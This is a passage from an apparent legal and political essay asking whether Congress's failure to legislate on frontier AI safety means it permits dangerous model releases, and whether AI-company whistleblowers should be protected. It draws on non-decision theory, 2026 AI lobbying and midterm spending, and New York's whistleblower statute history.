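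That is a good reason to expect detailed rules about models to arrive late, but a poor explanation for the lack of whistleblower protection, because a law protecting whistleblowers doesn't have to describe the technology. Grassley's bill covers reports about a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Those words would apply as well to the models of 2030 as to today's. Alexander traces the approach to Colorado's response to Covid-19. Safety rules could not keep up with the emergency, so the state protected workers who raised legitimate safety concerns.

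### Whether the law really trails technology

Bennett Moses objects to the metaphor of a race between law and technology, which treats them as being at measurable points on one track. She notes that many inventions, such as the electric can opener, need no new law. She distinguishes four kinds of legal problem that an invention can cause. People may want a new rule for it, they may not know how an old rule applies to it, an old rule may cover too much or too little, or an old rule may rest on an assumption that is no longer true.

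LawAI's example contains at least three of these. No rule deals with the release of a dangerous model, nobody can be sure whether a court would call the release negligent, and a whistleblower statute that covers only lawbreaking is too narrow. The pacing argument fits the first fairly well but not the third, which lawmakers could fix without knowing anything about AI. Catherine Coward, the psychiatric nurse in Georgia, lost her case for the same reason the AI employee would, and her complaint was about hospital understaffing, which had nothing to do with new technology.

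Jones's *Does Technology Drive Law?* (2017) goes further and denies that technology drives law at all. One of her cases is the OncoMouse, a mouse that scientists engineered to be prone to cancer. The United States granted a patent on it, but Canada's Supreme Court refused one in 2002 under a patent law with almost identical wording. Americans treated the mouse as another small step in genetic engineering, while Canadians saw it as something much newer. Jones concludes that people in a legal system decide whether an invention is new enough to need different treatment, and that their politics and culture affect the decision.

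Her argument is a useful warning to both sides. Someone who says that AI is too new for Congress to have judged is taking a position on how new it is, and Senator Cruz takes the opposite one when he says that existing law governs AI. But whether AI in general is new doesn't affect the narrower point about facts that lawmakers have never seen.

Dickinson develops Cruz's position. ChatGPT once falsely said that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. He argues that a court can deal with a statement like that without any new rule about machines, because defamation law has never required the defendant to have written the words. He cites a 1983 Georgia case about liability for a phone book that turned a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", into "Get it in rear". Negligence and product liability extend to AI in much the same way.

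Dickinson admits that some cases are harder. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, and nobody can trace the error to a particular choice by its designers, the victim may be unable to prove that anyone was at fault. He thinks courts could use tools they already have, either to leave the victim without compensation or to make the manufacturer pay without proof of fault.

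If he is right, existing law applies to frontier AI more than the pacing argument assumes. But this does little to protect the fired employee. People generally sue for negligence after somebody has been hurt, and the employee is trying to warn the government before that happens. Section 1102.5 protects reports about violations of statutes, rules and regulations, and a release that a jury might later find careless does not obviously violate any of them.

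Dickinson, who argues for restraint, also accepts the central premise of the pacing argument. He wants legislators to hold back because they cannot know in advance what a new technology will do. If they cannot know, their restraint can't be an informed judgment that the effects are acceptable.

Legislatures can also act quickly. Congress passed Section 230 within a year of the Prodigy ruling that prompted it. Dickinson himself complains that lawmakers tend to rush. In 1901, for example, Minnesota required elevator operators to have licences, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. He also cites a list of over 150 federal bills on AI from the Congress that sat in 2023 and 2024.

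Those bills limit how much the pacing argument can explain. The argument is convincing when only a company's staff know about a dangerous capability, because lawmakers cannot have judged test results they have never seen. It also has some force for technical standards that might be out of date before anyone could vote on them. It is much less convincing as an explanation of why Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI safety. Members had heard about the risks in broad terms and had plenty of drafts to choose from, so a lack of time and knowledge can be at most part of the reason.

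## The non-decision argument: lobbying and blocked votes

The non-decision argument holds that Congress has no general law on frontier AI because people who benefit from not having one kept the question from a real vote. If that is right, the absence of a law is no more a judgment about the risk than if lawmakers had never heard of it. Suppose a town's largest employer makes drones. Every councillor has heard complaints about drones, and most would vote for a ban, but nobody wants to propose one and be blamed if the factory moves away. The council's minutes would contain no motion on drones, just as they would if all the councillors were content.

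### Power over the agenda

The argument grew out of a dispute about how to determine who runs a city. In *Who Governs?* (1961), the political scientist Robert Dahl studied New Haven by selecting important decisions on matters such as redevelopment and schools, and recording whose proposals succeeded. He found that different people prevailed on different subjects. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, objected that this method detects only power used in making decisions. They thought power also works by confining decisions to "safe" issues. A place's dominant values, its political procedures and the existing relations between groups can keep a grievance from becoming a question officials have to answer.

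Their example was Springdale, the pseudonym of a small American town that two sociologists had studied. The school administrators there had serious grievances but expected to lose, because they knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that its leaders settled everything by unanimous vote, and that few of those leaders came from the professions. The administrators therefore kept quiet, and the town's leaders never had a request to turn down.

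Bachrach and Baratz distinguished a non-decision from deciding not to act and from deciding not to decide. If Springdale's leaders had heard the administrators and refused them, or had put the matter off, they would have made a decision that others could respect or criticise. The leaders did neither, so their silence was not a judgment that others could defer to.

An AI company's staff are in a similar position to those administrators. They know about a problem and can predict what will happen if they raise it, and the illegality requirement makes that outcome more likely. Lawmakers may be silent about a dangerous release partly because the people who knew about it feared for their jobs. If so, citing that silence as a reason to leave those people unprotected is circular.

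### Gary and East Chicago

In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson looked for non-decisions in local politics by comparing Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations and about equally dirty air. East Chicago passed an air-pollution ordinance in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962. If cities acted when pollution got bad enough, the two should have acted at about the same time.

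Crenson traced much of the difference to U.S. Steel, which had founded Gary and dominated its economy, whereas several steel companies shared East Chicago. He found little sign that U.S. Steel had fought regulation. One campaigner, who wished there had been a fight, recalled that its executives would agree that the pollution was terrible and then do nothing either way. Local politicians guessed how the company would react without testing whether they were right. Crenson concluded that the company's reputation for power, "unsupported by acts of power", had been enough to keep the issue from emerging.

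The cities differed in other ways, which weakens the comparison. For instance, Gary had a strong party organisation, and East Chicago did not have one when it passed its ordinance. Crenson therefore also used interviews with local leaders in fifty-one American cities. He found that air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power, even after he allowed for how dirty the air was.

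Nelson Polsby, who defended Dahl's approach, suggested that the people of Gary may simply have preferred steel jobs to clean air, in which case the city's inaction gave them what they wanted. The political theorist Steven Lukes replied that it is fair to assume people would rather not be poisoned, at least if cleaner air would not put them out of work. But nobody in Gary could be sure whether it would, and the city delayed finding out by putting off the debate for so long.

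### Five kinds of inaction

Not every failure to act is a non-decision in this sense. In *Inaction and public policy*, McConnell and ’t Hart (2019) sorted the reasons policymakers do nothing into five types. These types help to answer whether inaction amounts to permission, although McConnell and ’t Hart were not asking that question. The examples and last column of the table below apply the types to frontier AI.

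| Type of inaction | Why policymakers do nothing | Example for frontier AI | Does it amount to permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated | They decide not to act, or not to act yet | A senator concludes that a safety rule would do more harm than good, or waits for better evidence | Yes if the senator has weighed the rule and rejected it; no if the senator is waiting |
| Ideological | They believe government should stay out | A senator opposes special rules for any new technology | Yes, but only in general terms |
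| Imposed | They expect powerful people or institutions to block them | A sponsor drops a bill because a committee chair will not schedule it | No |
| Reluctant | They lack the tools or the money | Drafters cannot find a reliable safety test to put in a statute | No |
| Inadvertent | They overlook the problem | Nobody outside the company has seen the test results | No |

Waiting under uncertainty is a decision about timing, for the reasons given in the pacing-problem argument. Ideological inaction is harder to classify. A senator who thinks markets and courts should deal with new technology does have a view that covers frontier AI, and voters may have elected the senator because of it. But like the blanket rule in von Wright's "closed" legal system, the view also covers products the senator has never thought about, so it is poor evidence of what the senator thinks about any particular release.

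A legislature's inaction is usually a mix of several types, because its members have different reasons for it. Speaker Johnson's remarks about China suggest calculated inaction, while a member who supported a safety law but saw no way to get it past him would be an example of imposed inaction. A chamber can fail to act even when only some of its members, perhaps only a few, have accepted the risk.

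McConnell and ’t Hart concede that people can reasonably dispute which type a case belongs to. Their example is a reform that a powerful lobby blocks. One could say that the government gave up the reform unwillingly, but it also made a pragmatic choice not to fight the lobby, so its inaction was intentional too. A defender of democratic deference could use this to argue that a blocked bill is a decision after all.

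A sponsor who drops a bill has decided that a fight would use up time and goodwill and end in defeat. That doesn't imply that the sponsor finds the conduct the bill targeted acceptable, and typically the sponsor thinks the opposite. Whether inaction was intentional is therefore a poor test of whether lawmakers permitted the conduct, since they can choose not to act without approving of it.

McConnell and ’t Hart also see no reason to prefer action to inaction in general. Calling something a non-decision does not show that lawmakers should have acted. If they had considered the question properly, they might still have voted the rule down.

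### Whether anyone can observe a non-decision

Critics of Bachrach and Baratz doubted that anybody could study an event that did not happen. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, argued that the idea of non-decisions rests on unrealistic assumptions about political life and requires data that are hard or impossible to get. Even the data researchers could collect, he argued, would not support sensible conclusions about who holds power. Writing in the year Crenson's book came out, he noted that nobody, including the scholars who introduced the idea, had yet done empirical research explicitly on non-decisions.

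Bachrach and Baratz anticipated part of this criticism in 1963. They granted that a non-decision is invisible, but argued that researchers can observe the grievance that never became an issue and the values and procedures that held it back. Comparing Gary with East Chicago also gives some idea of what Gary might have done without a single dominant company. McConnell and ’t Hart recommend such comparisons and point to research on why some governments responded to AIDS much earlier than others.

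Wolfinger's objection also applies to those who infer permission from silence. They too are explaining an event that did not happen, and have to guess at motives from the same limited record. If that record can't show that a lobby kept a bill from a vote, it probably can't show that lawmakers weighed the risk and accepted it either. Both sides therefore have reason to rely less on silence and more on what legislators said and did about particular bills.

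Debnam made a different criticism in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975). He thought Bachrach and Baratz had failed to distinguish covert control, in which particular people secretly suppress an issue, from the general bias of a political system, which favours some issues over others without anybody directing it. General bias can even work against the people in charge. Debnam admired Crenson's ingenuity but complained that the fifty-one cities in Crenson's study had become "little more than statistical artifacts". He accepted that it was legitimate to ask why a city had not done something, and thought the answer concerned power if the inaction was intentional.

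The difference matters for assigning blame. If an industry's lobbyists quietly persuade a committee chair to bury a popular bill, many people would call that an abuse. If the bill dies because the session is short and the Senate's rules require sixty votes to end debate, perhaps nobody has done anything wrong. In neither case has the legislature judged the conduct the bill addressed to be acceptable, so "not forbidden" doesn't imply "acceptable". The case for deferring to the outcome anyway is stronger if the cause was a general bias against passing bills, since the procedures that produce it apply to everybody's bills.

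### How often the status quo wins

Most proposals for new federal law fail, whatever their merits. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues took a random sample of 98 issues on which lobbyists were working in Washington between 1999 and 2002. They interviewed more than three hundred lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for up to four years. On roughly six issues in ten, policy did not change. Because policy so often stays the same, a bill's failure is weak evidence of what lawmakers think of the conduct it would have banned.

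The same researchers found that the side with more resources won only about half the time. One reason is that large organisations usually faced other large organisations. Another is that existing policy reflects earlier contests, so wealthy groups may have won what they wanted years before the study and only have to defend it. The sample also consisted of issues that lobbyists were already working on, so it would have excluded an issue like air pollution in 1950s Gary, which powerful interests kept from coming up at all.

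In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined whose opinions predict policy. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes to national policy and checked whether each change happened within four years. They estimated the views of middle-income people and of people at the 90th income percentile, and scored the positions of 43 powerful interest groups. The views of middle-income people predicted policy fairly well on their own, but hardly at all once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of the affluent and the interest groups. The government adopted a change about 18 percent of the time when only a fifth of affluent people supported it, and about 45 percent of the time when four-fifths did.

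Newspapers reported the result as proof that America was an oligarchy, and other researchers soon challenged it. Middle-income and affluent Americans agree on most issues, which makes it hard to separate their influence statistically. In 2015, Omar Bashir used simulations to show that the method could miss real influence by ordinary citizens. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the same 1,779 questions. The affluent got their way on 53 percent of those and the middle on 47 percent. Gilens and Page replied that ordinary people's success is a coincidence if they get what they want only when richer people want it too.

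That dispute is about who wins when people disagree. Both sides accept that policy is hard to change, whoever wants the change. In Gilens and Page's data, even changes that 80 percent of the public supported were adopted only about 43 percent of the time. The absence of a law is therefore poor evidence that the public, or the legislators who answer to it, approve of what the law would have forbidden.

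This advantage helps opponents of a federal safety law for frontier AI, but it works against AI companies when they want a new law from Congress, such as one that overrides the states' rules.

### What AI companies spend on lobbying

AI companies have greatly increased their lobbying since 2024. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than in the same quarter of 2025. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

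Older technology companies spend more, but their spending has not always grown. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, put Google's federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 at around $6.5 million and Microsoft's at around $5 million, about the same as in earlier years. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the most of any big technology company. Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce the role of money in politics, counted $20 million spent by eleven technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations between January and March in *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026).

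These totals show that the companies care what Washington does, but not what they asked it to do, because federal disclosure forms list the subjects of lobbying without the client's position. The companies also spent much of the money on matters that have little to do with dangerous models, such as data centres.

The companies want different things too. Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying spending to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, well above OpenAI's $2.22 million. But in February it had also announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that, according to the Ohio public radio station WYSU (2026), opposes federal efforts to freeze state action without adequate safeguards. Not all of Anthropic's money can therefore be counted as industry spending against regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO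 that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but the 2026 campaign spending shows that this was an exaggeration.

### The 2026 midterms

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates it helps. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 campaign, according to figures from the tracker Tech Influence Watch cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Most of the money belonged to two rival networks.

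Leading the Future favors light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Public First favors stronger safeguards and gets much of its support from Anthropic. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had together given more than $2 million to the Public First super PAC, so some OpenAI employees were funding the network opposed to the one their president funds.

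Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that such money buys policy. The center, which campaigns for tighter rules on election spending, counted over $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. It says the money affects who can afford to run, who wins close races, and whether the winners later support laws that their backers oppose. It compares the AI donors with the cryptocurrency industry, and with oil and drug companies before that.

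The two networks' biggest contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, as Leading the Future had wanted, but to Micah Lasher, whom neither network had backed. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) noted that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" (Fortune, 2026). *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (Axios, 2026) warned against reading the race as a simple case of AI money getting results.

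In the general election, the industry's largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where Leading the Future's Republican arm and a super PAC that supports data centres spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham's Senate campaign. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by about four points. Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican on whom Leading the Future had spent $590,428, also lost. Leading the Future and Public First supported opposing candidates in Florida's 25th District, where Leading the Future's Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, beat the Republican on whom Public First had spent $857,426. Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost.

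Leading the Future could still point to many winners, because it spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that such a record is misleading because a group can build a high success rate by funding candidates who are going to win anyway. Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency super PAC, advertised a success rate of about 92 percent. By White's count, it won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI groups together had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election.

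These results are evidence against the simplest version of the non-decision argument, in which the industry buys the Congress it wants. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that groups favouring faster AI development had struggled to turn spending into victories. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

A more careful version of the argument relies on fear, as Crenson's account of Gary did. White thinks much of the crypto groups' influence over Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of what the groups could spend. A legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8.1 million to defeat Bores might decide against sponsoring a safety bill, even though Lasher's victory had other causes. The industry would have influenced the legislator without winning anything or making a threat. But this influence depends on reputation, and White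 argues that losing close races has weakened the crypto groups' reputation. The AI groups' poor results may weaken theirs too, though nobody can tell until the new Congress has had time to act.

Even if the fear is real, frontier AI in 2026 does not look much like Gary in the 1950s. The issue is already public. POGO cited a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harms. No single company dominates as U.S. Steel did, since some of the largest frontier developers are openly fighting each other about regulation. Bachrach and Baratz noted that once a suppressed issue becomes public, its opponents have to fight it directly, and ordinary decision-making replaces non-decision-making.

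Agenda exclusion in the strict sense is therefore a weak explanation for the lack of a general safety law. Imposed inaction is more plausible, because even a well-known bill can die without a vote. Showing that this happened would require evidence of who blocked a particular bill and why. Agenda exclusion fits dangers that only a company's staff know about much better, since the lack of public debate there may be due to people keeping quiet.

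### What the public wants

The non-decision argument is stronger if voters clearly want rules that their representatives have not delivered, and polls suggest that they do, at least in general terms. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) found that 58 percent worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent worried that it would go too far.

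Public concern was still high just before the midterms. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a September CNN poll in which more than 75 percent of people had fears or concerns about the growth of AI. On election day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan.

None of this is a mandate for a particular safety law. People who fear AI may be thinking about jobs or their children's schoolwork, and those who vote against a data centre may be worried about electricity bills. People can also easily tell a pollster they want safety rules when the question doesn't say what the rules would require. A member of Congress might reasonably conclude that voters want something done, without knowing whether they want developers to report test results, get a licence or pay for the damage their models cause.

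The gap between the polls and the law does not prove that lobbyists defeated the public either. In Gilens and Page's data, changes with 80 percent public support failed more often than they succeeded across every kind of policy, including many in which no industry had much at stake. But the polls do undermine the claim that Congress's inaction reflects public acceptance of the risk.

### Persuasion and obstruction

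Lobbying is also a lawful way to take part in politics. The Constitution protects the right to petition the government, for companies as much as for anyone else. Companies also know things legislators need to know. An AI company's lobbyist may be the first person to tell a senator that a draft bill's definition would catch harmless models, or that the test it requires does not work. Supporters of AI safety laws lobby as well. If lobbying were enough to make a legislature's decision undemocratic, hardly any federal statute would count as democratic.

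Anyone making the non-decision argument therefore has to distinguish lobbying that persuades legislators from lobbying that stops them from acting on their views. If a lobbyist convinces a senator that a rule on dangerous releases would drive research abroad, and the senator votes against it for that reason, the senator has judged the rule, perhaps badly. A believer in democratic deference should respect that vote even though a company paid for the lobbyist. But if the senator still thinks the rule is needed and lets it drop because a super PAC might spend millions on a primary opponent, the senator has not accepted the risk, even though Congress fails to pass the rule in both cases.

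## The case for deferring to a legislature that has not decided

A believer in democratic deference could fully accept both the pacing argument and the non-decision argument. Perhaps lawmakers never saw the test results, or a committee chair blocked the bill that would have dealt with them, and nobody in Congress ever judged the release acceptable. The believer would still say that neither the employee nor a judge may make that judgment for them. In the town with the drone factory, the warden may know that the councillors are afraid of the factory, but a warden who starts fining drone pilots is still making a by-law that nobody voted for.

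This defence rests only on a claim about who is entitled to decide, not on companies having strong permission. That makes it harder to answer and closer to what judges say. Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, told Bloomberg Tax in 2024 that Congress needed to create rights for AI workers because courts would be reluctant to act when lawmakers had not.

### Authority that comes from procedure

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that a legislature's decisions deserve respect whatever the reasons behind them. People disagree about justice, often in good faith, but on many subjects they still need a common rule. Since they can't agree on which rule is right, they need another way to choose one. Voting gives each person's view equal weight, so even the people who lose are treated with respect. Legislators may vote for bad reasons, or each for a different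 reason, but the statute still binds people because its authority comes from the procedure.

On this view, showing that a senator kept quiet about AI out of fear does little to weaken the case for deference. Senators also vote for statutes out of fear, and nobody thinks a judge may ignore a statute for that reason. It is hard to see why bad motives should matter more when the legislature has passed no law.

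But Waldron attaches authority to the text that legislators voted on, and an absence of law has no such text. He also doubts that a large assembly has any shared intention behind the text it passes. When a bill never reaches the floor, no vote gives weight to anyone's view. His account explains why a judge must apply section 1102.5 as California's lawmakers wrote it, and it would also explain why a judge must respect a vote to let companies release dangerous models. It doesn't explain why anyone owes the same respect to a legislature that held no vote.

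A defender of deference can answer that under legislative procedure the law stays as it was when no bill passes, and that everyone who takes part knows this. A judge who declines to invent a new rule is therefore following the existing rules, and doesn't have to treat the legislature's silence as a command. This is a better argument, but it makes the case for deference depend on where the existing rules came from.

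The case for deferring also depends on whether the hurdles that keep old law in place are worth having. In *The Federalist*, Alexander Hamilton conceded that the president's veto would sometimes stop a good law, but thought stopping bad ones was worth it. Frank Easterbrook (1994), a federal appeals judge who also taught law at the University of Chicago, argues that requiring both houses and the president to agree does good by reducing the amount of legislation and exposing the bargains behind it. If lawmaking is meant to be hard, we should expect a long period without an AI statute when people haven't agreed on one, and a court that supplies the rule anyway lets one side skip the hurdles.

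That argument covers the hurdles in the Constitution, but some of the most important hurdles aren't in it. The Constitution doesn't mention committee chairs or the filibuster, and the Federalist Society essay on congressional inaction calls such obstacles "extra-constitutional". Each house may write its own rules, and those rules may be good, but anyone defending them has to argue for their merits and can't just say that the founders wanted lawmaking to be difficult.

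### Leaving it to private arrangement

Easterbrook made his best-known argument for restraint in *Statutes' Domains*, a 1983 article he published before he became a judge. David Strauss quotes its opening question in *Statutes’ Domains and Judges’ Prerogatives*: when does a court construe a statute, and when does it hold the statute inapplicable? Strauss notes that the difference can seem unimportant at first because the person relying on the statute loses either way.

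A court that construes a statute may fill a gap with whatever it thinks lawmakers would have wanted, while a court that holds the statute inapplicable turns to other sources of law. Easterbrook wanted courts to hold a statute inapplicable unless lawmakers had resolved the question or had plainly told judges to develop the law themselves. People's own arrangements would stand unless a law displaced them.

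One of his reasons is that each Congress lasts only two years. The laws it enacts stay in force, but anything it might have enacted with more time remains undecided and passes to a new Congress with new instructions from the voters. A judge who fills the gap in effect extends the old Congress's term beyond the two years the voters gave it.

Easterbrook (2010), in *Judges as Honest Agents*, grants that a legislature may be passive because of procedural obstacles and not because it agrees with the rules in place. He defers anyway, because only what legislators enact counts as law, and even an accurate poll of what they all favoured would not.

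For an AI worker, the private arrangement is mainly the employment contract. A tester worried about dismissal could ask for a clause that bars the company from firing anyone for reporting a serious danger. Leading AI researchers are in such demand that some could probably get it. Easterbrook (1990) explains why even a one-sided background rule may do little harm in commerce. If everyone knows that sellers win all warranty disputes, buyers will pay less. By the same reasoning, a company that is free to fire people for their warnings should have to offer higher pay.

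In a warranty dispute, however, the people who bear the loss also agreed on the price. Most of the people in danger in LawAI's example have no contract with the company. A higher salary might compensate the tester for keeping quiet, but it would not compensate anyone the weapon kills. The confidentiality agreements that the signatories of the 2024 open letter complained about were also private arrangements.

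The law also plays a larger part in "private arrangements" than the phrase suggests. *Sunstein, Statutes, and the Common Law*, a review of work by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argues that law has always regulated supposedly private matters in ways that favor the powerful. It adds that a Black American would find it odd to hear that law first became involved in private discrimination in 1964. In the AI case, courts will enforce the company's confidentiality agreements and protect its trade secrets, so if they also dismiss the employee's claim, they have hardly left the two sides to settle the matter themselves.

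*Statutes' Domains* doesn't require a court to dismiss that claim, either. It does forbid a judge to extend section 1102.5 to a danger that breaks no law. But the judge must then turn to other sources, including judge-made law, which in most states includes the claim for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy. Whether courts should widen that claim is a separate question, and New York's highest court has given a more practical reason not to.

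### What a court can find out

Joseph Murphy joined American Home Products in 1957 and rose to assistant treasurer. He alleged that he had uncovered at least $50 million in illegal manipulation of secret pension reserves, which inflated the company's income growth and let senior officers collect unearned bonuses. He told top management, as he said the company's rules required. The company dismissed him in April 1980, when he was 59. Cardozo School of Law's *Case Sequence* (2019) reprints the decision in *Murphy v. American Home Products* (1983) and the New York cases that led up to it.

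Murphy asked the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, to recognise a claim for abusive discharge. Courts in Connecticut, Illinois and West Virginia had already done so for employees who disclosed illegal activities. The majority declined, saying such a significant change was "best left to the Legislature", though it accepted that the at-will rule might well need radical changes.

Its main reason was that a legislature can gather more information than a court. A legislature can find out what the public wants, hear from everyone a new rule would affect, and investigate the likely consequences, while a court hears two parties who are each trying to win. Lawmakers could also set different standards for different kinds of jobs and apply a new rule only to future dismissals, which would be fairer to employers who had relied on the old one.

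*Weiner v. McGraw-Hill*, which the same court had decided four months earlier, illustrates the problem. The majority held that a publisher might have bound itself by promising in its staff handbook to dismiss people only for good cause. Judge Wachtler dissented, partly because he expected employers to leave the state, and cited the roughly 60,000 jobs New York had lost to business migration between 1975 and 1980. The majority replied that there was no sign of employers leaving California, Michigan or Massachusetts, whose courts had gone further. Neither opinion contained much evidence about what the ruling would do, and the judges had no good way to gather more.

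A legislature is plainly better placed than a judge to decide whether an AI company should have released a model. That decision requires evidence on how much the model adds to what a determined person could learn elsewhere, how likely anyone is to misuse it, what competing models can do, and what would be lost by delaying its release.

The fired employee's lawsuit raises a narrower question: whether the employee reasonably believed that the release was seriously dangerous. The judge need not decide whether the release was wise, and courts judge the reasonableness of people's beliefs all the time. The difficulty is deciding which dangers are serious enough. Even Judge Meyer, who dissented in part in *Murphy*, agreed that the court should not create the new claim, partly because courts elsewhere had struggled to define the public policies that would support it.

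### Losing a vote

Deference also lets political disputes end. Most bills fail, and the supporters of a failed bill can nearly always blame a hostile chair, a crowded calendar or a rich opponent. If they could then persuade a court that the legislature had never really decided, few defeats would be final. Judges might also accept this argument more readily from losers they agreed with. Easterbrook shares this concern, writing that a judge who is confident that today's Congress would enact X really means "I favor X".

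Easterbrook's favourite example is *Illinois Brick Co. v. Illinois* (1977), in which the Supreme Court held that only direct purchasers could sue under federal antitrust law. If steelmakers fix prices, the carmakers who buy the steel can sue them, but the people who buy the cars cannot. Justice Brennan wrote in dissent that Congress was sure to change this. Easterbrook pointed out that Congress still had not done so thirty-three years later, despite persistent proposals.

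Brennan was certainly wrong about what Congress would do, but that doesn't show that Congress came to agree with the ruling. Car buyers who each lose a little money to a price-fixing scheme are badly placed to get a bill through both houses, while the companies they would sue have strong reason to oppose it. Most states have since allowed such suits under their own laws.

In *Statutory Default Rules* (2008), Einer Elhauge, a Harvard law professor, raises two further objections to having courts correct for lobbying. Calling a group's influence disproportionate requires a view of how much influence it ought to have, and people disagree about that as much as they disagree about policy. He also asks why anyone should obey a legislature's clear statutes if lobbying discredits what the legislature wants.

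These are good reasons to distrust a judge who claims to know how a blocked vote would have gone, but weaker reasons to treat every failed bill as a rejection, as New York's legislature soon showed.

### New York from 1981 to 2021

The *Murphy* majority noted in a footnote that New York's lawmakers had considered whistleblower bills and adopted none. A 1981 bill would have protected employees whose actions benefited the public. A 1982 bill covered reports of legal violations that posed a substantial and impending danger to public health or safety, and a 1983 bill covered "certain illegal or hazardous activities". Meyer pointed out in his dissent that the 1982 bill was already back before the legislature. Someone who read only the majority's footnote could easily have concluded that the legislature opposed protecting whistleblowers.

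In 1984 the New York legislature passed section 740 of the Labor Law, which was close to the 1982 bill. It protected an employee who disclosed a practice to a supervisor or a public body, but only if the practice broke a law, rule or regulation and the violation created a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Before going to a public body, the employee had to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to correct the practice. In 1996 the Court of Appeals held, in *Bordell v. General Electric*, that the employee had to prove an actual violation. In California, a reasonable belief is enough, even if it is mistaken.

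The court had left Joseph Murphy's problem to the legislature, but the law the legislature passed, Section 740, would not have helped him. He said that he had reported illegal accounting, and inflating a company's income does not normally endanger anyone's health or safety.

The court did not fill the remaining gap. In 1987 it rejected another finance executive's claim in *Sabetay v. Sterling Drug*. The next year, a California appeals court observed that New York did not follow California on such claims, in a passage collected in Go Syfert's *Sabetay v. Sterling Drug, Inc* (1987). The New York court made an exception in 1992 for a law-firm associate who had insisted on reporting a colleague's misconduct, as the profession's rules required. In 2012 it refused to extend the exception to a hedge fund's compliance officer.

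In 2021, the legislature rewrote section 740. Since January 2022 it has protected employees who reasonably believe that a practice either breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Previously, it roughly required both. An employee in New York who reported a release like the one in LawAI's example could now rely on the danger alone.

People who favour deference can find much support in this history. The legislature acted a year after the court asked it to. Its 1984 law included details that a judge would have had trouble justifying in a single case, such as the duty to go to a supervisor first. The law's narrow scope also looks deliberate, because a bill before lawmakers a year earlier had mentioned hazardous activities as well as illegal ones. Until lawmakers themselves changed that scope thirty-seven years later, a New York judge who protected reports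 of lawful dangers would have been going against a limit they had written.

Critics can point out that anyone who read the failed bills of 1981 to 1983 as a rejection would have been wrong within two years, and that workers lost their jobs while the narrow version was in force. It isn't clear that the legislature's judgment changed only in 2021. Republicans controlled the state senate for most of the period, Democrats won it in the 2018 elections, and the amendment passed less than three years later. These dates are consistent both with a defender of deference's view that the election worked as it should and with a critic's view that one chamber may have been able to hold up a popular change for years.

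The history supports deference much better after the legislature made a choice in 1984 than it does in 1983. It also comes from a state whose legislature acted. Georgia's courts also leave the matter to lawmakers, and that did not help Catherine Coward, the psychiatric nurse who reported understaffing.

### A rule that judges made

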